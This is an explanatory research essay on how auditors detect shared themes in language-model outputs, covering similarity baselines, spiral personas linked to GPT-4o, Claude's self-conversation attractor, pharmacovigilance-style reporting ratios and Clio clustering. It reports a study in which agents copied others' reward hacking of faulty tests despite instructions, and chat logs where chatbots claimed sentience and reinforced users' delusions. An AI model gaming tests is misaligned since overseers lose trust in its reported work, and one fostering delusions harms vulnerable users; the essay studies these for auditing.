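Time was also an unusually uniform topic, with the highest intra-model similarity of the twelve (0.854, compared with 0.741 for food). When Claude Fable 5 assigned one main idea to each of 100 responses per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the responses about time but only 23% of those about nature. Judging by the river example alone would therefore overestimate how uniform the models are.

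### How high is a similarity of 0.8?

Answers to the same prompt will be more similar than answers to unrelated prompts if the writers, human or machine, stay on topic. Comparing them with random pairs therefore makes a similarity of 0.8 look more unusual than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of 0.11, and that only about 1 pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8. But a random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

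They therefore measured the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified different ideas using clusters of embeddings for 50 prompts and, as a check, labels by Claude Fable 5 for 15 of those prompts. With the clusters, the median similarity was 0.72 and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. With the labels, the median was 0.70 and 20% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

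Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the 32% and 3.1 times the 20%, so an effect of about two to three times remains under the stricter baseline.

Some excess was inevitable, because the full set of pairs includes those that share an idea. People would share ideas too. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people asked to write a metaphor about time might well choose it often. To find out whether models choose it more often than people do, researchers have to give both the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this in a small pilot, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers. Their stricter baseline, however, may hide some convergence, because it consists of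 models' responses, and any style that all the models share when they write about a topic raises the baseline as well.

The figure of eight models also lacks a baseline. If it made no difference which model wrote a response, a random draw of 50 from the 1,250 would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125. The draw would then contain about 21.9 different models on average (25 × 0.875), and eight is between that and the minimum of one. Nobody has measured how many different people would be represented in such a set if 25 people with varied styles had written the responses.

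Schaeffer and colleagues write, "We do not resolve whether the Artificial Hivemind is real." They dispute the published evidence for it but leave open whether models are more uniform than people and whether embedding similarity measures what readers mean by variety. Jiang and colleagues had already acknowledged that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression and that embedding similarity may miss some variation in creative writing.

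The dispute also shows why an auditor shouldn't apply one threshold to all conversations. In the reanalysis, the typical similarity of different-idea responses ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts. A program that flagged everything over 0.8 would flag those 11 prompts even if the models gave every user a different idea. Scores also depend on which embeddings are used. The same responses had an average intra-model similarity of 0.805 with OpenAI's embeddings and 0.831 with Google's. Similarity is also a mediocre guide to shared ideas. A pair of responses that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, when chance would give 50%. To find out whether users keep meeting the same theme, it is safer to define the theme and count how often it appears.

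### Shared ideas and individual manners

Embedding similarity also misses much of what distinguishes one model from another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures, including word overlap, sentence structure, layout and the way a response opens and closes. They also asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of responses. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.417 with the judges' ratings of similarity in meaning, while a method that matched the responses sentence by sentence reached 0.606. The judges gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852 a score of 3 out of 5 for similarity in meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity in form.

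To put the 25 measures on one scale, Qiu and colleagues convert each into a distance D, so that larger values mean less similar responses, and calculate

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_inter is the average distance between different models' responses to the same prompt, and D_intra is the average distance between one model's responses to it. D_random is the average distance between responses paired at random across all prompts and models. N is 1 when two models' responses differ no more than two responses from the same model, and 0 when they differ as much as random pairs do.

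For embedding similarity, the three distances are 0.895 (random), 0.176 (inter) and 0.101 (intra), so N is 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91. The models say similar things, and by this measure they are nearly interchangeable. N is much lower for one measure of word overlap (0.34) and for the use of headers (0.24). Each model also tends to begin and end its answers in its own way, and N is only 0.12 for openings and 0.10 for closings.

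If many users report getting the same idea from a model, such as the river, they would probably have got it from its competitors as well. A shared unusual opening phrase or sign-off is better evidence of a habit particular to the model.

### Why different models share a theme

When every model produces a theme, the cause is probably something the models share. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data, or the use of one model's output to train another, but they did not test either. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage of training at which the similarity begins. In two open model families, it was already strong after the first round of fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Later stages increased it only slightly.

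They then fine-tuned a pre-trained Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught the format "[topic] is a …". None of the 30 metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons they expected. The model's answers still centred on one comparison for every topic except hope, where they varied more. These tendencies presumably came from pre-training.

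Next they added one training example per topic. An example that used the model's existing favourite metaphor raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. An example that compared the topic to food had no such effect. After training on a metaphor that began "Time is a sandwich", the model never used the sandwich and chose the river in 48% of its responses. It adopted the implausible comparison only after training on five to seven copies of the example.

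Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing favourites and does not introduce new ones. The experiment with repeated copies suggests a weaker conclusion, because a handful of copies among about a thousand examples did introduce a new favourite. A developer could accidentally give a model a theme of its own if the fine-tuning data repeated that theme. A theme common to all models, like the river or the lighthouse keeper Elias, is more likely to come from data or training methods that developers share. It remains unclear why pre-training favours one comparison over another. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appeared in the pre-training text did not by itself predict how strongly models converge on it.

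### Choosing a baseline

An auditor can compare the answers with at least five baselines. Each row of the table assumes that the theme is clearly more common, or the answers clearly more similar, than in the baseline.

| Baseline | What the comparison rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to unrelated prompts | Any two responses would be this similar | The users' shared request may explain the similarity |
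| Responses to the same prompt with different ideas | The shared topic, language and format explain all the similarity | People might choose the same idea just as often |
| Other models' responses to the same prompt | Any current model would do the same | The cause may be the model or the product around it |
| Responses from an earlier version of the model | The theme is an old habit that the update left unchanged | The update may have changed the model, its instructions or both |
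| People's answers to the same prompt | The theme is simply the usual human answer | Every model may share the theme |

Other models and earlier versions of the same model are the most useful baselines for judging whether a model has a peculiar disposition, but the two can lead to different conclusions. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between a model's own responses changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of these, newer models repeated themselves more. The distance between different models' responses changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of these, the models moved apart. A newer model may therefore repeat a theme more often than its predecessor even while models in general become less alike. Researchers also need to plan comparisons with earlier versions in advance, because providers withdraw old models.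 When Schaeffer and colleagues later checked whether the wording of their prompt had mattered, two of their 15 models were no longer available.

Human answers are the hardest to collect, but studies of other tasks include some. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgments, cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in structure. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Some of the Hivemind effect would therefore probably remain after comparison with a proper human baseline, but we can't tell from these results how much.

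Agreement among models has to be compared with agreement among people. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which asked models to rate emotions as members of various cultures would, found an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people. The models therefore resemble one another more than they resemble people, but they may not agree with one another more than people do, because people's ratings could also be highly correlated with one another.

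Whichever baseline an auditor uses, its prompts should match what users asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried versions of their metaphor prompt with instructions to avoid clichés or to avoid what most language models would write. With the strongest version, the most common idea made up an average of about 35% of the responses that Claude Fable 5 could classify, down from 48%. If a model's users often ask for originality but the baseline prompts don't, the model will look less inclined to clichés than it is.

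A high baseline makes even unanimous reports weak evidence. Suppose that a typical model uses the river in 80% of its metaphors about time, and an auditor suspects that one model uses it in 95%. Each independent report of a river multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so ten in a row bring it only to 5.6, which is less than a single report of the rare theme contributed in the earlier worked example. If one of the ten users got a different metaphor, the ratio would drop to about 1.2.

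## What can public reports of the same strange theme establish?

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT users began posting on Reddit that their chatbot had woken up. Their posts shared a vocabulary of spirals, recursion and flames, and many included rows of alchemical symbols. This theme is unusual, unlike the river as a metaphor for time, so even a few independent reports of it should be strong evidence of a disposition in the model. However, it is hard to find out whether these reports were independent.

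The fullest report is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published in September 2025. Lopez manually reviewed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites to learn what chatbots were writing to people who had developed delusions while using them. She found that the delusions were a small part of a wider pattern, which she named "spiral personas". In this pattern, the model plays a character that claims to be self-aware and encourages the user to help create more characters like it.

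In a typical case, the user said in April that they had "awakened" ChatGPT. In May the user introduced the persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a long manifesto the model had written. In June the pair, who called themselves a "dyad", started a project, such as a campaign for AI rights or a website for "Spiralism", a quasi-religious doctrine that Lopez thinks the models largely invented. By July some accounts posted almost nothing but AI-written text. Lopez warns that the order and timing varied a lot.

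Certain details kept recurring. The Spiral stood for unity among AIs, self-awareness and growth. The persona called its self-awareness "the Flame" and the user a "Flamebearer", and it often used the word "ache" for its lack of memory between chats. Lopez considers triangular alchemical symbols a good sign of such a persona.

She later said she had recorded 115 cases, including harmless ones. She guessed, without much confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all. ChatGPT had about 800 million users at the time, so her guess amounts to between 1 user in 400,000 and 1 in 80,000. A pre-release test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss a theme that rare.

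### The evidence for GPT-4o

Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. A trickle of cases followed, and then a surge at the start of April. The flattering version of GPT-4o that many people blamed, which OpenAI withdrew at the end of April, came out weeks after the surge began. Lopez mainly suspects an update of 27 March. She also considers the feature of 10 April that let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. Users said that it helped their personas develop, but it was also released after the surge began, so it could not have started the surge unless OpenAI had already been testing it on a very large scale.

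Lopez also traced nearly all of the cases to ChatGPT, with rare exceptions such as a man who seems to have used only DeepSeek. Other models could continue a persona that a user brought over from ChatGPT. She suspects that almost any model will produce a persona if a user tries to get one, but that only GPT-4o did so "out of nowhere".

GPT-4o's popularity may account for much of this. Lopez cites an estimate that it served 65% of ChatGPT's queries, so about 75 of the 115 ChatGPT cases would involve it even if every ChatGPT model were equally likely to produce such cases. Lopez often had only circumstantial evidence that a ChatGPT case involved GPT-4o. If the style of the text was part of that evidence, the reasoning is partly circular.

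On 7 August OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and posting about the theme slowed noticeably. We would expect this if the theme came from the model. If it were spreading purely from user to user, the posting should have continued, because the forums were still there. This was a weak test, though, because after users campaigned for GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it within days, and some new cases appeared to start after the retirement.

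### Seeds and the places where they circulate

A "seed" is a short prompt that users pass around because it is supposed to awaken a persona. Lopez found few transcripts, but the users in them had often started with a seed. She tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, which people in these communities complained was less "emergent" than GPT-4o, and about half worked.

If a text produces the persona about half the time on a different model, some of the persona must come from the text. A former user who commented on Lopez's post similarly reported that a "personality sigil" condensed from earlier chats brought back the same persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason before answering tended to drop it. Neither test had a control, so we don't know how often an equally mystical prompt not designed as a seed would have worked.

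Spread can also look like the sudden onset. If there were ten cases at the start of February and the number doubled every week, there would be 2,560 by the end of March, and most people would notice them only in the last two or three weeks. An update should affect many unconnected users within a few days, a pattern that would be visible in precisely dated cases. Lopez gives the timing mostly by month, which is too coarse to tell the two apart.

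Her search method also made the cases look more alike, because she recognised them by their characteristic style and themes and searched communities devoted to AI sentience. If GPT-4o had "awakened" for someone with a different personality and no interest in spirals, she probably wouldn't have collected that case. The strongest predictors she noticed among users were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Users interested in mysticism may well have raised spiritual subjects themselves.

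Lopez offers decent evidence that some users reached the theme independently. Some were upset to find their own insights in other people's posts and thought that someone had stolen or leaked them. People who had knowingly pasted in a seed would be unlikely to react that way. But users who had copied the theme had no reason to complain, so we can't tell how large the independent group was. Lopez also leaves open whether the word "ache" arose separately in many chats or passed between them.

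One reader of the post proposed a compromise, comparing a seed to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold on contact. A prion transmits hardly any information, since the other proteins could already fold that way. On this view, the circulation of seeds determines who meets a spiral persona, and the model largely determines what the persona is like. Another commenter, John David Pressman, reported that he and his friends had repeatedly met related themes, including recursion, strange loops and the void, in older models that had only been pre-trained. He had posted an example from Llama 2 in September 2023. If he is right, language models could produce related themes well before GPT-4o's update, though he and his friends went looking for them.

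### Tests that would separate the model from the seeds

The most direct test would be to give the same neutral opening messages to the versions of GPT-4o from before and after 27 March, with memory off and no seed. If the later version produced spiral personas much more often, that would suggest that the update contributed to the surge. If both versions almost never produced one, the surge would have to come from something else, such as copying or the memory feature.

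Complete transcripts would show whether the user or the model first wrote about spirals. With exact dates, an analyst could check whether later cases clustered around earlier posters and repeated accidental details, such as a typing error in a seed. It would also help to look at users writing in a language that had no published seed yet. Lastly, researchers could run one seed on many models. If every model produced the same persona, most of its character would come from the seed, while different personas would suggest that the models shaped them.

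Research on complete chat logs has shown that chatbots really do write this kind of thing, so the posts were not simply inventions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages from its 19 participants. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and at least once in all but one of the participants' logs. Every participant discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes with it at least four times.

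We can't estimate how common such chats are from these logs, because many of the participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in press stories, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. One log also shows a participant developing a seed. The participant asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into several conversations and kept improving it, until the chatbot said the message had caused "emergent behavior". Those conversations agree with one another, but they share the message, so they add little to the effective sample size.

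*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited GPT-4o and GPT-5 for the same kind of spiral. Its research assistants noted that GPT-4o spoke of itself as conscious both in ChatGPT and through the API, which developers use to access the model directly. ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions therefore can't be the whole cause. One research assistant noted that GPT-5 "seems to understand very well its position as a machine", but another saw it redirect the user and reinforce the delusion in a single sentence. These remarks describe individual chats, so they don't show how often either model behaved this way.

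### What Claude says to Claude

Users copying one another can't explain a theme that also appears when the model talks only to itself. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, released with it in May 2025, describes an experiment in which two instances of the model talked to each other with only an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space to represent silence.

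Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points. The company says nobody trained the model towards it. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls being startled when he read through the transcripts one night and found nearly the same progression in all of them.

Lopez believes that spiritual bliss and the spiral personas are the same phenomenon. Anthropic's counts from 200 of Claude's conversations with itself, each 30 turns long, support her only in part. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, but the spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of them. The emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but a single transcript contained 2,725, or about 91% of the total. These conversations therefore resemble the spiral personas much more in their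 mysticism than in their use of the spiral.

The pattern also depends on the situation. When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a task or a role, about 13% of conversations reached that stage within 50 turns.

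Similar conversations were far rarer with real users. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of an intermediate version and found 1,787 in which Claude expressed extreme happiness. Of these, 3.87% belonged to a cluster about recursive philosophical exploration of consciousness, which is about 69 conversations, or 1 in 3,600 of those screened. The screen would have missed calmer discussions of the same subject, but the gap is still large enough to show that a theme can be nearly certain to appear when a model talks to itself and very uncommon in its conversations with users.

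The usual explanation is that a small bias grows when a model keeps responding to its own output. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, comparing the model to an image generator that repeatedly copies its own pictures until they become caricatures. Suppose spirituality could be measured, and each reply were 10% more spiritual than the one before. After 30 replies, the conversation would be about 17 times as spiritual as it was at the start (1.1³⁰). A user who answers every message warmly, or pastes the persona's words back in, could have a similar effect, while one who asks about a spreadsheet would interrupt it. This explains how the conversations become so extreme, but not why the model has the initial bias.

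Some other models behave similarly. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, let copies of seven models talk freely to each other for 60 messages and classified the conversations on a six-stage scale whose last two stages are spiritual. Four models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached the spiritual stages before the halfway point and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The tendency therefore isn't limited to Anthropic's models, and not all of them show it. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the classifying, and being given that scale may have made it too quick to find the spiritual stages.

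The opening instructions matter too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a region of embedding space distinctive to that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

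The most common topic is different in newer Claude models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a later round of tests with 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%), but Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity (46%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself (50%). The 35% for Opus 4 is well below the original 90–100%, probably because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic, so the measured prevalence depends heavily on how an analyst defines the theme.

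A user who contributes almost nothing can reveal a model's tendencies in much the same way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes conversations in which the user kept writing "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model began writing stories or newsletters to entertain itself. These became more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns and often touched on loneliness. The pattern is as consistent as spiritual bliss, but the theme is different.

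These experiments make it quite plausible that a model could produce mystical talk of consciousness without influence from a forum. They don't establish that GPT-4o did, because none of them let GPT-4o talk freely to itself.

### Copying among identical agents

Copying can create convergence even when every participant runs the same model and that model rarely shows the behaviour on its own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which correct code always failed one of the visible tests because that test was faulty. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the test, and counted any that did as cheating.

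In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. In separate teams where agents had no earlier work to look at, 2 of 314 cheated.

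The model had almost no tendency to cheat on such problems until it saw another agent's work. But someone who saw only the last of those rounds would find nearly 60 cheats in a typical network and might well conclude that the model cheats unprompted.

The comparison of 44% with 2% slightly overstates the effect of copying because agents in one network worked on the same problem, and some problems presumably lead to more cheating than others. Seeing honest code fail also led some agents to cheat, and 14% did so when all six teammates had failed. Vaid got firmer evidence from experiments that controlled exactly what each agent saw. Including one cheat marked as accepted in the record of teammates' work raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's rate was high even without an example because agents in that experiment were told that code passing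 the visible tests would be accepted.

Vaid also checked whether cheating agents had copied the code they saw, and in the first experiment all of them had written their own. An investigator who looked only for repeated wording would have missed the influence. The same could happen with spiral personas, since a model can restate a seed's ideas in new words.

Susceptibility to copying is itself a disposition. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. For GPT-4o, we would therefore want to know how likely a spiral persona is after a seed and how likely it is without one. Lopez's evidence suggests that the first probability is high. The second has not been measured, though it is what people usually mean when they say that GPT-4o had a tendency to awaken.

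Models may also shape the texts that spread. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used a language model to rewrite prompts over many generations and kept the versions that AI agents passed on most successfully. The prompts promoted causes as different as whale welfare and the supremacy of one country, but they tended to acquire the same vocabulary of consciousness, persistence, resonance, mirrors and echoes. Users who refined their seeds separately might likewise have arrived at similar wording because it worked. But the models in this study came out after the spiral posts and may have learned the vocabulary from them. Lopez found that many manifestos were explicitly meant to enter the training data of later models.

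### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Regulators who monitor medicines also depend on voluntary reports. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but many never do, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. One common remedy is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the same share for other drugs. For a theme in chatbots' replies, the formula is

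PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of the theme for one model and b is the number of all other reports about that model, while c and d are the corresponding numbers for other models. If 60 of 1,000 reports on one model mention spirals, against 40 of 4,000 on the others, the shares are 6% and 1% and the ratio is 6. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0 to 8.9 if the reports are independent. By a common rule of thumb in drug safety, a ratio of 2 or more is a signal if there are at least three cases and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Regulators treat a signal as a reason to investigate, not as an estimate of risk.

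The ratio completely removes some biases and has no effect on others. In the table below, the other models always have 40 reports of the theme among 4,000. Model A starts with the same 1% share, 10 among 1,000.

| What changes for model A | Reports of the theme | All reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| It gains three times as many users | 30 | 3,000 | 1.0 |
| Its users become twice as likely to post about anything odd | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
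| It becomes six times as likely to produce the theme | 60 | 1,050 | 5.7 |
| Press coverage makes users six times as likely to report the theme | 60 | 1,050 | 5.7 |
| A copied prompt adds 50 cases | 60 | 1,050 | 5.7 |
| It becomes six times as likely to produce the theme, and 4,000 people complain about flattery | 60 | 5,050 | 1.2 |

A model's popularity and its users' general readiness to post cancel out because they affect both numbers equally. The ratio also corrects for a theme being unusually fun to share, as long as it is equally fun for users of every model. But a real disposition, a wave of publicity and a popular seed can all give the same result. The last row shows the opposite error, in which a flood of unrelated complaints hides a real change. That could easily have happened with GPT-4o in late April 2025, when many people were complaining about its flattery.

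A news story about a drug's side effect prompts people to report symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, even though the drug is no more dangerous than before. Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting. Coverage of chatbots can also create new cases, because readers can try a seed they find in an article and then have a genuine case to report. To limit both effects, an analyst can calculate the ratio only from reports that predate the first widely read story and exclude cases that began with a known seed.

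Lopez's cases can't supply a ratio, because she collected only reports of the theme and had no other reports to compare them with. The choice of forum would also matter. If 90% of the reports about other models in a community about AI sentience concerned awakened personas, the ratio for the model in question couldn't exceed about 1.1, even if every report about it mentioned one. A general forum for chatbot users would be a much better place to count.

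## How are shared themes found in private conversations?

A provider can look for strange themes in a random sample of its own transcripts, without waiting for users to report them. The sample will include conversations without a given theme as well as those with it. Reading the transcripts is hard because users send millions of messages a day, many of them private. Providers therefore have language models describe each conversation, then look for groups of similar descriptions.

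The tool with the fullest public documentation is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic built it mainly to learn what people use Claude for and to catch abuse. It can also help find Claude's own dispositions, but only if the analyst chooses the facets for that purpose.

### From a sample to a map

To study general use, Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random. To compare languages, they picked Claude's responses at random and kept the conversations these came from, which made long conversations more likely to be selected. For example, if 5% of conversations contain 40 responses each and the rest contain two, the long ones make up 5% of a sample picked by conversation but about 51% of a sample picked by response. A theme confined to long conversations would then look about ten times as common in the second sample.

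The analyst can narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic had Claude keep only the conversations that related to American politics or voting.

Next, Clio extracts facets from each transcript. It calculates simple ones, such as the number of turns, directly. For the others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the conversation and answered a question such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" It was instructed to use at most two sentences and no names or other proper nouns. Another model turned each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers. Because Clio embeds only the answer, details missing from the answer can't affect the clusters.

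Clio groups the embeddings with k-means, which tries to make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σ |x − c(x)|²

Here x is the embedding of one answer, c(x) is the centre of its cluster, and the sum runs over all the answers. K-means alternates between assigning each embedding to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its cluster. Neither step can increase J, because an embedding changes cluster only if another centre is nearer, and the average of a set of points is the place with the smallest total squared distance to them. There are only finitely many ways to divide the answers, so the program always stops, though sometimes at a poor division.

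Suppose that four answers each have two coordinates, one for subject and one for tone: (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1). Two are about cooking and two about code, and each subject has one calm answer and one gloomy one. Grouping them by subject puts the centres at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), and J is 1. Grouping them by tone puts the centres at (2, 0) and (2, 1), and J is 16. If the program started with the tone centres, it would stop there, since every answer is already nearest to its own centre. Analysts usually guard against this by running k-means from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest J. Here they would get clusters by subject, and someone who wanted to study tone would have to change what the embeddings represent.

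For large samples, k, the number of clusters, can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the values of k they used, because people who run networks of fake accounts could use them to estimate how much activity would go unnoticed. They found that k-means worked surprisingly well, although many boundaries between clusters are arbitrary because conversations vary continuously and don't fall into separate types.

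To name a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 50 randomly chosen answers from it and the 50 nearest answers outside it. It then wrote a short title and a description that fitted the cluster but not the nearby answers. Clio discards clusters below the aggregation threshold.

Thousands of clusters are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40, small enough for Claude to read at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has about 100 in the middle.

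Analysts can browse the result as a tree, or as a two-dimensional map on which similar clusters lie close together. They can also colour the map by another facet, such as language, to see which tasks are especially common in Spanish.

Clio can lose much of a conversation's detail as it groups conversations into broader clusters. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked for concepts that affect people daily and are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio's summary described this request and added examples such as time, money, rights and beauty, which presumably came from the model's reply, since the user had asked for a list. Clio put the conversation in the cluster "Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life", which was part of a broader cluster about explaining philosophical concepts. That cluster was part of the top-level cluster "Explain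 concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which also includes a conversation about how to use less of a graphics processor when fine-tuning a language model. None of these cluster names includes the examples from the summary.

### What the accuracy figures measure

To test the whole pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics from 20 known categories. Clio summarised and clustered them without access to the categories. Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the 20, which put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It was lower, at 84%, for 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material.

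Human reviewers also checked individual steps on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and most of the inaccurate ones were summaries of long conversations that left out some of the user's requests. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations cost only $48.81 at the prices of the time, including $45 for extracting facets. Answering one more question about each conversation would have nearly doubled the cost, to about a tenth of a cent per conversation.

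These figures are good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but they aren't evidence that it would discover an unexpected habit of the model, because nobody had planted such a habit in the artificial replies. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic points out that it measured accuracy only on facets about topics, and advises against citing the figures to support clusters that describe the model's behaviour or users' emotions.

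A better test would use a model with a known habit and check whether the habit appeared among the clusters. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using a related method that compares two models. Both models reply to the same prompts, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and a program clusters the differences. The researchers used 1,000 prompts from WildChat to find the differences and 500 others to check them.

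One of their models had learned to give risky financial advice. The method detected the harmful advice, even though it appeared on only 3.4% of the 500 prompts. Another model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and the method missed this. It found only that the model's replies were shorter, less detailed and sometimes faulty, all real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues investigated and found that the model hadn't expressed its assumption in these replies, so no analysis of the transcripts could have revealed it.

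### A habit that crosses tasks

Suppose a model compares something to bees in 1 of every 500 conversations, whatever the topic. Its provider samples a million conversations and sorts them by task into 2,000 clusters of about 500 each. About 2,000 of the conversations contain the comparison, so the average cluster has one. If a model reads 50 answers to name a cluster, the chance that one of them comes from such a conversation is roughly 10%. Even that answer probably won't mention bees, because it describes what the user wanted done. The finished map will have clusters for tasks like spreadsheets and baking but won't show the habit, and a sample ten times as large would have the same problem.

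The conversations can be grouped by theme if the analyst asks about the model's replies. For example, a user might ask for help with a broken spreadsheet formula, and the model might fix it but also compare the cells to a honeycomb.

| Question about each transcript | Answer for this conversation | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| What task is the model being asked to perform? | Repairing a spreadsheet formula | It joins hundreds of others about spreadsheets |
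| What was unusual in the assistant's reply? | A comparison with a honeycomb, though the user had not mentioned bees | It joins other unprompted comparisons with bees |
| Does the reply mention bees before the user does? | Yes | It adds one to a count |

The question about unusual features works for discovery. Suppose the answer is "nothing unusual" for 90% of the conversations and the analyst sets those aside, leaving 100,000. If the model that reads the transcripts flags the bees in 80% of the 2,000 cases, 1,600 of the remaining answers will be about them, enough to fill about three clusters of 500.

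The analyst can then return to the task facet and colour the map of tasks by whether bees appeared, which shows where the habit occurs. Similar requests might explain the habit if nearly all the bees appear in gardening advice, but they can't if the rate is about the same in coding and cookery.

Clio's instruction to leave out proper nouns removes some evidence regardless of the question asked. A summary of an Elias Thorne story could mention a lighthouse keeper but not his name, even though the name is better evidence of a common source.

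### Asking about the model's side

Asking a model what is unusual about a conversation finds bees in a spreadsheet, but it would probably miss Elias. A model that reads a single story about a lighthouse keeper has no reason to call it unusual, since the theme is remarkable only because so many stories share it. For such themes, it is better to ask a neutral question, such as who the main character is, and compare the answers with a baseline. Using a provider's own model as the reader may also be a problem, because a model that shares the habit could classify it as normal.

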